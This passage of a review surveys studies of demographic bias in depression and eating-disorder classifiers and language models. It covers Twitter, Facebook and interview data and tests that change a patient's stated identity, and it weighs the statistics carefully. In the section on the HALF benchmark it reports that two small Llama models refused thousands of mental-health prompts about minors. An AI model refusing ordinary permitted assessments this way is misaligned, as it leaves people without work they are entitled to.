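On CLPsych, F1 was 0.77 for white women but 0.41 for women of colour. On Multitask, it was 0.83 for white men but 0.45 for men of colour. Women of colour had the lowest score on CLPsych but the highest on Multitask (0.91), while men of colour had the lowest score on Multitask but did well on CLPsych (0.76). Researchers had collected the two datasets in nearly the same way, so this reversal suggests that the scores for small groups depend heavily on which few people happen to be in them. The published confidence intervals are narrow,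 at most 0.035 either way, but they describe an average over 100 retrained models and don't account for how few people are in the small groups.

F1 also has a weakness as a measure of fairness, because it depends on the base rate. In the earlier invented example, the classifier satisfies equalized odds, yet F1 would be 0.59 in the group where 10% of people are ill and 0.79 in the group where 30% are. Part of a gap in F1 may therefore reflect a difference in the share of people who are depressed in each group. Base rates cannot explain all of the disparity here, because Aguirre and colleagues also compared error rates directly and found differences. The average difference between groups on their equal-opportunity measure was 0.25 on CLPsych and 0.18 on Multitask, where 0 would mean no difference.

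### How much does under-representation explain?

Having too few people of colour in the training data does not fully explain why the classifiers make more errors for them. In one test, Aguirre and colleagues drew equal numbers of people from each group and gradually enlarged the training set. Scores rose for every group, but error rates stayed higher for people of colour even when all groups had contributed the same amount of data. Scores for the smaller groups also kept rising after all their members had been included and only people from other groups were being added, so some of what a classifier learns from one group carries over to another.

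Second, they changed the mix of people in Multitask. Two versions matched the proportions expected from the national surveys, and a third contained equal numbers from each group. These were the F1 scores:

| Training data | White women | Women of colour | White men | Men of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Matched to first survey (NESARC) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
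| Matched to second survey (CDC) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Equal numbers | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The gap between white men and men of colour fell from 0.38 to about 0.20 in all three versions. In the version with equal numbers from each group, men of colour gained only 0.03 while white men lost 0.15, so most of the narrowing came from the classifier getting worse for white men. Men of colour gained more, about 0.10, in the versions matched to the surveys, but a large gap remained. Representation therefore matters but does not explain the whole difference.

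Another possibility is that the usual signs of depression do not apply to every group. Many studies have found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns. In CLPsych, the depressed and control users of colour did not differ in this respect, and in Multitask the depressed and control men of colour did not either. Where the signs were weaker, the classifier also performed worse. (Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together, which could hide a difference, because later research found that the two move in opposite directions as depression worsens.)

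### Boy bands and dialect

In a follow-up study, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, two of the same researchers, Aguirre and Dredze (2021), examined what the misclassified people had been writing about. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and then estimated how much of each topic's use came from people the depression classifier had misclassified.

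On Multitask, one of the topics most associated with errors was the boy band One Direction. Misclassified users accounted for 95% of the topic among men of colour, compared with 16% among white men, 9% among white women and 2% among women of colour. Tweets about the band were more common in the depressed group, probably because of when and how researchers collected the data, so the classifier could learn to treat fandom as a sign of depression. The same thing happened with the Harry Styles fan accounts described earlier. Such a rule can work for people who resemble those in the training data but fail for others.

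Men of colour were the smallest group in the dataset, so one or two enthusiastic fans could produce a figure like 95%. In the other three groups, a topic made up of words such as "mental health" was more common among depressed users than controls, but this was not true for men of colour. Aguirre and Dredze conclude that the depressed men of colour in the dataset were probably not representative of depressed men of colour in general.

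In CLPsych, one of the topics most associated with errors was made up of words typical of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Misclassified users accounted for 58% of the topic's use among women of colour and 25% among white women. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the dataset contained too few examples of the dialect and that the classifier was oversensitive to it. These percentages don't show whether the classifier wrongly flagged speakers of the dialect or missed their depression, and the two errors would need different remedies.

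### Black and white Facebook users

The Twitter studies relied on guessed identities and self-disclosed diagnoses. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided both problems by recruiting participants in the United States who stated their race, completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. Of 2,179 recruits, 2,121 had written at least 300 words, but only 438 of these were Black. Rai and colleagues therefore matched Black and white participants by age and gender, which left 868 people, half of them Black. About three quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, in the mild range. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 14,300 words for white participants and 12,600 for Black participants.

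Across the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often and "we" and "our" less often, as earlier studies had found. But when Rai and colleagues analyzed Black and white participants separately, the use of "I" rose with depression only among white participants. Black participants used "I" more often on average, but their use of it did not vary with depression. Use of "I" varied about as much among Black participants as among white participants, so a lack of variation does not explain the difference.

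Negative emotion partly followed a similar pattern. Of the 23 negative topics associated with depression in the full sample, five rose with depression only among white participants. These topics were not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, despair, and feeling anxious and misunderstood. The other 18 showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, so some of the words people use to express low mood may apply to both.

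Rai and colleagues then trained one model on white participants' posts and another on Black participants' posts. Both predicted PHQ-9 scores from words, short phrases, dictionary categories and 2,000 topics. A second pair of models used text representations from BERT, a neural language model released in 2018. The researchers tested every model on people who were not in its training data and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

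| Model trained on | Features | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| White users | words, categories, topics | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | words, categories, topics | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| White users | BERT | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| Black users | BERT | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. This share is about 15% for the model trained and tested on white users, but under 2% for Black users, whichever group the model was trained on.

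Under-representation does not seem to be the whole problem, so adding more Black users to a dataset of this kind would probably not be enough to close the gap. A model trained entirely on Black users' posts predicted their scores much less well (0.126) than the white-trained model predicted white users' scores (0.392), even though the two models had similar amounts of text from equal numbers of people. It also did no better for Black users than the white-trained model did (0.126 against 0.132). However, a few hundred people is a small training set for thousands of features, and a much larger one might reveal signs that these models missed.

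The difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.47 for the first figure and from 0.04 to 0.22 for the second. Predictions as weak as those for Black Facebook users are not rare in this field, even when researchers do not separate people by race. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.16 between actual depression symptoms and those predicted from dictionary-based features of people's tweets, though the comparison is loose because the platform and features were different.

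Like the subgroup AUC, a correlation within one group cannot show whether a model raises every member's predicted severity by the same amount. There is reason to suspect such a shift, because a model that learns from white users that frequent use of "I" indicates depression will, other things being equal, overestimate the average severity of a group that uses "I" more often for reasons unrelated to depression. Aguirre and colleagues cite an earlier study in which classifiers estimated that depression was more common among Black and Hispanic social media users than among white ones. In the two national surveys they used, the rates were the same or higher among white people. An upward shift in the predictions could explain this mismatch, but so could illness that the surveys missed.

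Because the correlation is weak, the model's predictions for the most depressed Black users will, on average, be only slightly higher than its predictions for other Black users. The model could therefore overestimate the group's average severity and still fail to identify the members who need help most.

### What the Facebook result means

Rai and colleagues offered two explanations: depression may not show in the language of Black people, or it may show in ways the researchers had not examined, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. Their paper drew two published objections in July 2024.

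De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argued that Facebook is a public place where many people hide what they feel. Black users may have more reason to do so because their depression can be tied to experiences of racism. They might express the same feelings in a text message or in therapy. De Freitas also noted that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity, so one average may describe few of them well. On this view, the posts contain little evidence of depression, so a better classifier of public posts would not help much.

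The other objection was about the models. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argued that Rai and colleagues had used BERT in a weak way, taking its text representations as fixed inputs when they could have trained BERT further on the task or used a stronger model. Until someone had tried this, Wang wrote, it was premature to suggest that depression does not show in Black people's language. De Freitas made a similar point about newer models, which have been trained on far more text by Black writers. If Wang is right, a better model could detect depression from the same posts.

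Wang also pointed out that the model trained on Black users did better on white users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126), although models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. Neither of Rai and colleagues' explanations seemed to account for this, and Wang said that it cast doubt on the findings. But with 434 people in each test group, a difference of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. And if white users' posts contain stronger signs of depression, even a poor model that has learned a few general signs will do better on them.

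Rai and colleagues replied to both letters in the same month. According to the titles listed in Amedeo's bibliography *Articles published in Proc Natl Acad Sci U S A*, they maintained in their reply to De Freitas that social media language explains less of the variation in depression among Black people than among white people. The data support this much better than the broader claim that depression does not show in Black people's language at all. Sharath Guntuku, one of the study's senior researchers, told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the exact reason for the difference was unknown and could be how people use social media or how much they disclose there.

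The questionnaire is a third possible explanation for the gap. In *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, Gupta quotes the psychologist Ryan Boyd, who was not involved in the study, as saying that a model "is only as good as the measurement we are basing it on". Boyd sees growing evidence that standard depression questionnaires work less well for some groups, especially Black men. Rai and colleagues address this concern in their supplement, citing two studies, one of American students and one of American adults, which found that the PHQ-9 measures depression in the same way across racial groups. The questionnaire is therefore unlikely to explain a gap this large, particularly as most of the participants in Rai and colleagues' study were women.

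Rai and colleagues matched participants only on age and gender. Differences in income, education or reasons for using Facebook could still contribute to what looks like an effect of race, although the researchers write that their design rules out other variables.

### When the larger group does worse

Solans Noguero and colleagues' study of anorexia is a different kind of evidence that under-representation is not a complete explanation, because the classifiers did worse on women, who made up most of the cases. The dataset contained a year of tweets in Spanish by 503 people. Psychologists, psychiatrists and therapists read samples of the tweets and judged that 177 of the users, 127 women and 50 men, showed signs of anorexia or were in treatment for it. The 326 controls included people who used the vocabulary of eating disorders but showed no signs of having one.

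The researchers compared several common types of classifier, using more than 100 features of each person's writing and online behaviour. Overall, the classifiers missed only 4% to 6% of the people with signs of anorexia. But most of the classifiers missed women about twice as often as men, and all of them were less accurate for women.

Training a separate classifier for each gender widened the gap, by up to 500% in one type of model. Results for women were better when the training data included men. This fits the Twitter finding that some of what a classifier learns from one group helps with another, and makes it less likely that the problem was men's posts teaching the classifier the wrong signs.

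These differences involve very few people. If a classifier missed 5% of the 177 people, or about nine, and missed women at twice the rate of men, it would miss seven or eight women and one or two men. The study's headline figures show a larger gap, with the classifiers missing 8.2% of women and 0.5% of men. Missing just one of the 50 men would be a 2% rate, so the 0.5% must be an average over several runs or models. The direction of the gap was consistent across models, but its exact size is not reliable.

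The labels may also be part of the cause. Solans Noguero and colleagues compared each of five human labellers with the final consensus and found that four were more accurate on men than on women. Pairs of labellers also agreed slightly less often about women (a kappa of 0.81 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the labels for women contain more mistakes, more of a classifier's correct predictions for women will be counted as errors. Alternatively, signs of anorexia may be harder for both people and classifiers to recognise in women's tweets.

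### From fine-tuned networks to chat models

These studies used older models, either logistic regression on word counts or BERT with fixed representations, so their results are weak evidence of how a current chat model would handle the same posts. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared two later kinds of model on the same people. They trained MentalRoBERTa further on the task, and gave GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from OpenAI, an instruction and one to five labelled examples.

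The texts were transcripts of clinical interviews with 189 people, whose PHQ-8 scores determined who counted as depressed. The dataset included participants' gender and race, so the researchers did not have to guess them. The results below come from before any attempt to reduce bias, and those for GPT-4o-mini used a prompt with one example. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Group | Depressed participants | True positive rate, MentalRoBERTa | Balanced accuracy, MentalRoBERTa | Balanced accuracy, GPT-4o-mini |
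|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 53% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Men | 19 | 39% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| African American | 9 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 21 | 71% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

MentalRoBERTa missed every depressed Hispanic participant, but there were only three. GPT-4o-mini did worse than MentalRoBERTa for white participants and better for every other group. Among the racial groups, MentalRoBERTa did best for white participants and GPT-4o-mini did best for African American participants. The gap between these two groups' true positive rates was similar for both models, at about 25 percentage points with MentalRoBERTa and 26 with GPT-4o-mini. With nine depressed African American participants, a gap of that size amounts to two or three people.

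Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was less biased by gender than MentalRoBERTa. Their fairness score, which they call equalized odds, is 1 minus the difference in true positive rates between women and men, so higher is fairer. It was 0.86 for MentalRoBERTa and 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini, which flagged 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. But equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which this score leaves out. The balanced accuracies imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 36% of the men and 23% of the women who were not depressed, a larger gap than the one the score measures.

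The results for African American participants also bear on the dispute about Facebook. In a private interview, both models distinguished depressed from non-depressed African American participants well above chance, and GPT-4o-mini performed better for them than for any other group. This supports De Freitas's argument about the setting and counts against the idea that depression does not show in Black people's words. The support is modest because an interview designed to detect distress includes direct questions about mood, and the finding is based on nine depressed people.

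GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is well behind current models. A newer model might narrow the gaps found in older studies, depending on what causes those gaps. A model that understands dialect better could correct errors caused by unfamiliar wording, and one not trained on fans' tweets would be less likely to treat mentions of One Direction as a symptom. But no model can detect feelings that people leave out of their posts. Running a current model on Rai and colleagues' Facebook data would help separate these explanations.

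### Guessing who belongs to which group

Several of these comparisons depend on a second classifier that predicts the writer's group. In ordinary tests, the programs Aguirre and colleagues used were about 82% accurate for race and 83% for gender. Solans Noguero and colleagues inferred gender with a program that used people's names, profile descriptions and pictures, and was 84% accurate.

Such error rates distort comparisons between groups most when one group is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 depressed users are Black, and that a program correctly guesses whether a user is Black for 82% of Black users and 82% of others. It will label 82 Black users as Black, but also 162 other users, who will make up two thirds of the "Black" group. If a depression classifier detects 50% of the depressed Black users and 80% of the rest, its measured true positive rates will be about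 70% and 79%, a gap of 9 points instead of the true 30.

Random mistakes therefore tend to hide bias, while systematic mistakes can exaggerate it. A program that predicts race from vocabulary will identify Black users who write in African American Vernacular English more readily than those who do not. If the depression classifier also performs worse on that dialect, the comparison will mostly measure its performance on the dialect, even though the result is reported as its performance on Black users. Keeping only confident predictions, as Aguirre and colleagues did, removes many random mistakes but makes the systematic ones worse, because the remaining users are those whose writing is most typical of their predicted group.

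Aguirre and colleagues tried two other ways of labelling people's groups. In one, they guessed each person's group from half of their tweets and predicted depression from the other half. In the other, they guessed the group from people's names. The labels for individuals changed somewhat, but the depression classifiers performed similarly, which makes it less likely that the gaps came from the labelling method alone. Still, the follow-up study found tweets in Arabic and in African American Vernacular English among users labelled as white women, which Aguirre and Dredze took as a possible sign of wrong labels.

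Asking people is more reliable, but it costs more and limits the size of the sample. Rai and colleagues, for example, had 438 eligible Black participants. Asking can also still leave people out. Rai and colleagues dropped eight people who gave their gender as "other", and both the Twitter and the anorexia studies sorted everyone into male or female. None of these studies compared gay with straight writers, or immigrants with non-immigrants. Guessing such identities from posts would produce the same errors as guessing race, and would also create a list of people's presumed sexual orientation or immigration status alongside their presumed mental illness.

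## Does changing only the stated identity change the prediction?

A gap between groups of real writers cannot show whether a classifier is responding to the identity itself, so researchers test it with texts edited to change only the stated identity. In the experiments so far, this edit often changed the prediction, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to nearly 50 percentage points. A marginalised identity did not always raise the prediction.

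### Sixty versions of each post

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest tests in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. They tested ten language models, ranging in size from TinyLlama to GPT-4, and four older BERT-type networks, including MentalRoBERTa. Their eight datasets covered depression in emails from cancer patients, stress and suicide risk on Reddit, the causes of people's distress, and several other labels.

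Each text appeared in 60 versions, each attributed to a different identity: 2 genders, 5 races, 5 religions, 15 nationalities, 5 sexual orientations, 4 age groups and 24 combinations, such as "Muslim Saudi Arabian male". For the language models, the researchers put the identity in the instruction, which began "Given the post from". For the BERT-type networks, they added a phrase such as "As a Buddhist Japanese senior" to the end of the text.

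They measured fairness with an equalized-odds score, which rises as the true and false positive rates of the different versions move apart. Scores ranged from 6.2% to 50.0%. The table gives some of them, for prompts without worked examples. (Lower is fairer.)

| Model | Depression, emails | Stress, Reddit | Suicide risk, Reddit | Average of all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa | 28.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 | 17.8 |
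| GPT-4 | 10.1 | 38.8 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.4 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 38.8 |

No model was fair on every task. Gemma-7B was among the steadiest on the emails and among the least steady on stress, while MentalRoBERTa showed the reverse. MentalRoBERTa's low average may be partly due to the test, since a phrase added after a post is probably a weaker cue than one in the instruction.

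Wang and colleagues give the example of a post, attributed to a "Black female youth", about a family quarrel over money. The model predicted stress, and its explanation mentioned the frustration, the financial conflict and "the additional stressors of being Black, female, and young". The writer does not blame racism or sexism, so this is also an example of distress attribution. It is weaker evidence that the stated identity changed the prediction, because the quarrel alone could justify the label and a model's explanation does not always match what produced its answer.

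In one condition, the prompts encouraged this kind of reasoning by including three worked examples whose answers used identity as a reason. According to one answer, a writer was not stressed partly because, "as a Buddhist Chinese female", she came from a culture that values harmony. GPT-4's average score was almost the same with these examples (23.6) as without them (23.9).

### What the score measures when the label never changes

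Equalized odds normally compares different people, some ill and some well in each group. In this experiment, every group consists of the same texts with the same true labels. Suppose 100 posts show stress, and a model flags 80 of them when the prompt describes the writer as Christian and 90 when it describes the writer as Muslim. The 10-point gap means the added word changed at least 10 predictions. It does not mean the model detects stress better in Muslims, because the prompt assigned the religion and the actual writers may have had any religion or none.

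The score therefore measures sensitivity to the added words. A model that ignored them would score 0, even if it failed to detect stress in most of the Muslim Reddit users who were stressed. The score also doesn't show the direction in which the words change a prediction. Wang and colleagues write that models predicted problems more often for women and for Black, young, Muslim and LGBTQ+ writers, but they support this with one invented sentence for each group and give no counts.

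The highest scores are hard to interpret. For factors with more than two groups, such as race, Wang and colleagues used the standard deviation of the rates across groups. A standard deviation of 50 points would mean, roughly, that a model flagged every stressed writer in half of the groups and none in the other half. Three small models scored 50.0, but they seem unlikely to have done this for every factor. The scores are more useful for ranking models on one dataset than for estimating the share of predictions that changed.

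None of the eight datasets measures severity, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. The suicide-risk dataset, which Gaur and colleagues built from the Columbia scale, comes closest. But the analysis treated its labels as unordered categories, so mistaking suicidal thoughts for an attempt counted the same as any other error. GPT-4 also did poorly on this dataset, with an F1 of 35%.

### Removing the writer's own cues first

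Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, first had a language model remove gendered pronouns, country names and signs of age from each post, so that an added identity would not contradict the rest of the text. They then inserted 18 combinations of gender, age group (minor, adult or senior) and region (Western, Arab or Asian), and compared each result with the neutral version. *HALF* covers nine uses of language models, from hiring to translation, and its mental-health part reuses two of the datasets from the 60-version experiment.

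Mekky and colleagues describe these tasks as detecting suicide risk, but in one the model names the most likely cause of the writer's problem, and in the other it identifies which kinds of stress, such as work or family, the post mentions. The results therefore show whether a stated identity changes how a model categorises distress, not whether it makes the writer seem more ill.

Adding an identity had little effect on the larger models' accuracy. When GPT-4.1 had to name the cause of distress, its F1 was 42.5% on neutral posts and 1.7 to 2.8 points lower with an identity added. The drop was nearly the same for Western writers (2.2 points) and Arab writers (2.3), so most of it seems to come from adding any description of the writer. Claude 4 improved slightly on the same task for every group. On the stress categories, both models lost the most accuracy for minors (2.1 points for Claude 4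 and 1.4 for GPT-4.1).

Two small Llama models lost about 35 points of accuracy for minors, mainly because they refused to answer. One refused more than 6,200 prompts and the other more than 9,900, and each refusal counted as an error. A refusal doesn't show how ill a model judges someone to be, but a screening system built on such a model would leave many young people without an assessment. Both models also lost more accuracy for Arab writers than for Western ones (13.6 points against 7.2 in the smaller model).

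*HALF* also converts these changes into a fairness score between 0 and 1 by comparing each model with the others. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10, rated "poor", on the task on causes, although its average drop was only 2.4 points. The low score shows that the other models were steadier but gives little idea of how large the effect was.

In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 had equalized-odds scores of 21% and 22% on the same two datasets, while GPT-4.1's F1 moved by an average of 2.4 and 0.5 points. The newer model's results may have changed less because it is steadier or because Mekky and colleagues tested fewer identities. F1 can also stay the same while individual predictions change, if as many become right as become wrong. Researchers would need to publish the flip rate and the signed shift for the same posts to show which explanation matters most.

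### Rating the severity of an eating disorder

Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, measured severity. They took 30 descriptions of patients from published papers, 22 with anorexia and 8 with bulimia, and wrote four versions of each, in which the patient was a woman or a man living with a male or a female partner. In late 2023 they asked ChatGPT-4 to complete two questionnaires about each patient, and they repeated every rating three times.

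The Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire measures symptoms on a scale from 0 to 6. ChatGPT-4's average rating was 5.65 for men and 5.61 for women, and 5.63 for heterosexual and 5.62 for homosexual patients. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the ratings were close to the top of the scale, about 1.6 points above those of real patients, so a stated identity could hardly have raised them further.

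The other questionnaire measures quality of life. Its mental-health score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores are worse. Men averaged 12.8 and women 15.1, so ChatGPT-4 rated men as slightly worse off even though it gave both the same level of symptoms. Schnepper and colleagues knew of no evidence from real patients that would justify the difference, and they regard it as a bias. They also note that the difference is just below the 3 to 9 points usually considered meaningful to patients.

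The statistical support for this is weak. The published p-value of 0.04 applies to the gender gap among heterosexual patients, because the model uses heterosexual women as the reference group. Heterosexual men scored 12.1 and heterosexual women 15.3, while the gap among homosexual patients was only about 1.2 points. The researchers tested for effects of gender, orientation and their combination on two questionnaires, and with six tests, one result at this level could easily be chance. The scores were also bunched at the low end of the scale, about 20 points below those of real patients.

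Because of ChatGPT's content rules, Schnepper and colleagues edited out mentions of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, sexual abuse and drug use, all of which matter for severity. The experiment therefore did not test whether a stated identity would change the rating of a suicidal patient. They also tried MentaLLaMA, an open model specialised for mental health, but its ratings varied too much between repetitions to be usable.

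### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote 1,152 short case descriptions, half of which met every criterion for anorexia. The other half were deliberately ambiguous, with weight loss described more vaguely and signs that could also suggest depression. An opening passage gave the patient's gender, race, age group, income, fluency in English and whether they lived in a city. They asked ten models from five companies to name a single diagnosis.

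In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, the diagnosis varied widely with race:

| Patient described as | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| Latine | 71% | 7.4% |
| Black | 62% | 15.6% |
| White | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Asian | about 15% | 46.4% |

(The figure for depression in Asian patients follows from the other published percentages, since each group had the same number of cases.)

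In McCalla and colleagues' study, Latine patients got a depression diagnosis 2.9 times as often as white patients. The paper describes them as over nine times more likely to get one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is far too large to be noise. When the researchers reran 192 of the cases at a slightly different temperature (the randomness setting), 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same.

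Other details had smaller effects. The models diagnosed depression in 46.1% of cases for low-income patients, against 40.4% for high-income patients, and limited English also made a depression diagnosis somewhat more likely. They were less likely to diagnose women than men with depression (37.4% against 49.1%) or anorexia (17.5% against 29.8%). Their other answers included adjustment disorder and a different eating disorder.

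Each answer could contain only one diagnosis, so a higher rate of depression diagnoses for Latine patients meant a lower rate of other diagnoses, often anorexia. The higher rate therefore does not mean that the models rated these patients as more ill. Missing anorexia can be serious, because it has a high death rate and a patient treated only for depression may keep losing weight.

The racial averages also hide large differences between men and women. The ten models gave white women no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, which, given the average for white patients, means that white men received one about half the time. When McCalla and colleagues analysed men and women separately, Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had. The excess among Black patients therefore came entirely from women, and the published figures imply that about nine in ten Black women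 were diagnosed with depression. Among Latine patients, the men were diagnosed at around that rate.

Part of the explanation may be the low temperature. If two answers compete, the odds of getting one of them are roughly:

odds in the output = (model's underlying odds)^(1/temperature)

The temperature of 0.1 used here raises the model's underlying odds to the tenth power. Suppose the model gives depression a 40% chance and anorexia 60% for one patient, and the reverse for another. It will then output depression about 2% of the time for the first patient and 98% for the second. A moderate shift in a near-tie can produce a very large difference in diagnoses. The same would happen in any system that acts only on the model's top answer.

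Uneven wording might also explain the gap. The article's examples of ambiguous cases include patients who seem preoccupied with what they eat and a patient who denies any such preoccupation, and those descriptions point to different illnesses. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair and that they balanced the set as a whole, which would rule out this explanation. But a rate of zero in models from five companies is unusual enough that someone should check the published cases for uneven wording before relying on the exact percentages.

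The results only partly match the tendencies of human clinicians. According to the research that McCalla and colleagues review, clinicians tend to overlook depression in Black patients and to see anorexia as an illness of affluent white girls. The effect of income fits the anorexia stereotype, but the effects of gender and of being Asian do not. The researchers also cite an earlier audit in which models' diagnoses stayed fairly stable when race changed, but their treatment recommendations got worse.

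### Referring patients with stomach complaints

A stated identity can also affect whether a model flags a possible mental-health problem in a patient seeking care for something else. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used a language model to write 100 cases of patients with digestive complaints, which two gastroenterologists checked. Each case appeared without a stated identity and in 33 versions with one. Ten models answered four questions about every version, including whether to refer the patient for mental-health assessment.

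Referral decisions varied most. Compared with the version with no stated identity, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.44 for Black transgender men, 1.63 for Black homeless patients, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed patients. Homeless patients of every race had higher odds, but only some transgender groups did. Odds 1.5 times as high would raise a 20% referral rate to 27%.

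A referral doesn't directly measure predicted severity, because a model might recommend an assessment for different reasons. It might rate the patient as more distressed, attribute the stomach pain to stress, or predict that the patient has had less access to care. Homelessness and unemployment can themselves cause distress, so a referral may be easier to defend in those cases than when the only added fact is that the patient is transgender.

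### Which identities raise predictions, and by how much?

| Study | Outcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels for stress, depression and other problems | Sensitivity varied by model and task; direction given only in examples |
| Mekky and colleagues | Cause or type of distress | Accuracy fell by up to 3 points in larger models, most often for minors |
| Schnepper and colleagues | Symptom severity | No detectable effect of gender or orientation, but scores near the maximum |
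| Schnepper and colleagues | Mental quality of life | Men rated 2.3 points worse out of 100 |
| McCalla and colleagues | Diagnosis in ambiguous cases | More depression for Latine, Black and low-income patients; more anorexia for Asian patients and men |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | Referral for mental-health assessment | More for some transgender, all homeless, low-income and unemployed patients |

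Low income has the most consistent effect. In two experiments on different complaints, it made the models more likely to predict a mental-health problem or, specifically, depression. Evidence for transgender patients suggests a similar effect, but it comes from one experiment, in which only some groups were affected.

The evidence on women conflicts. The examples from the 60-version experiment suggest that models find more illness in women. In the experiments that give figures, ChatGPT-4 rated women as slightly less impaired than men, and the models in the anorexia study gave women fewer diagnoses of both depression and anorexia. However, two of the ten models in the anorexia study diagnosed anorexia more often in women. A developer cannot assume that a gender bias found in one model will have the same direction in another.

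For gay and lesbian patients, the only measured effect on a score was close to zero. The estimated effect on quality of life was half a point, with a plausible range from 3 points worse to 2 points better. These patients already had a severe eating disorder, and the text indicated their orientation only through a partner, so there could still be an effect when someone with mild symptoms writes "I'm gay".

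Race had the largest effects, but their direction varied. "Black" and "Latine" moved the diagnosis towards depression, and "Asian" moved it away. Grouping these patients as non-white would have averaged out part of the difference.

The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the form of the answer. When models chose between two plausible diagnoses, the results differed by up to 46 points between white and Latine patients, whereas scores on a scale barely moved. In the audit of pain ratings described earlier, nearly all the differences between patients were also within a quarter of a point out of ten. The experiments used different models and conditions, so the form of the answer may not fully explain the gap. But it would make sense for it to matter, because a small shift in a model's output can change which diagnosis it chooses while changing a numerical rating only slightly.

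More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the stated identity. Wang and colleagues found that larger language models generally had lower equalized-odds scores. In the mental-health, medical, legal and hiring tasks that Mekky and colleagues combined, fairness hardly changed between Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the anorexia study, the odds ratio for depression in Black patients was lowest in the smaller Llama model (2.7) and highest in the more advanced of the two Mistral models (11.7). All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

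### Are clear cases really safe?

The diagnoses in the anorexia study support the conclusion that a stated identity does no harm when the symptoms are obvious, but they could not have shown a small effect. Being Black halves the odds of an anorexia diagnosis, according to the study's estimate. If a clear case starts with a 99.9% chance of that diagnosis, halving the odds lowers the chance only to 99.8%. The identity could therefore influence the model equally in clear and ambiguous cases but change the diagnosis only in the ambiguous ones.

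This matters if a system uses the model's score for more than choosing a label. A clinic that sorts patients by risk could rank two clear cases differently because of a stated identity, even though both would receive the same diagnosis. The symptom ratings from ChatGPT-4 have a similar limitation, since nearly all the patients were severely ill and scored close to the maximum.

Other experiments only loosely support the idea that ambiguity increases the effect. GPT-4's predictions were steadier on the depression emails, which it classified well (an F1 of 92%), than on the stress posts (73%). But they were also steadier on suicide risk than on stress, even though GPT-4 performed worst on suicide risk. Poor accuracy can have many causes besides ambiguous text, including inconsistent labels, so comparing datasets is a weaker test than varying the ambiguity directly, as McCalla and colleagues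 did.

Many posts that a screening system has to judge are probably ambiguous, since people often mention being tired or fed up without listing symptoms.

### From a label in the prompt to a sentence in a post

Prompts that state identity up front may exaggerate the effect that a passing mention would have. Reddit users don't introduce complaints about money with "Given the post from a Black female youth". Such a label is part of the instructions, so a model may reasonably treat it as relevant to the prediction. The opening passage in the anorexia study is similar, since it lists six facts about the patient before any symptom.

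These tests could also underestimate the effect of identity. People usually disclose an identity because it is relevant to what they are writing, and the surrounding text often contains other cues to it. A model might respond much more strongly to a paragraph about coming out than to the word "homosexual" in an instruction. Tests that only prefix a label or change the partner's gender in a case description cannot show whether it does.

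Case descriptions also differ from posts because a clinician, researcher or language model has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People writing posts joke, digress and leave out context, and they do not arrange symptoms to fit a diagnosis. Language models partly or wholly drafted the anorexia and gastroenterology cases, which may make these cases more uniform than real patients' accounts.

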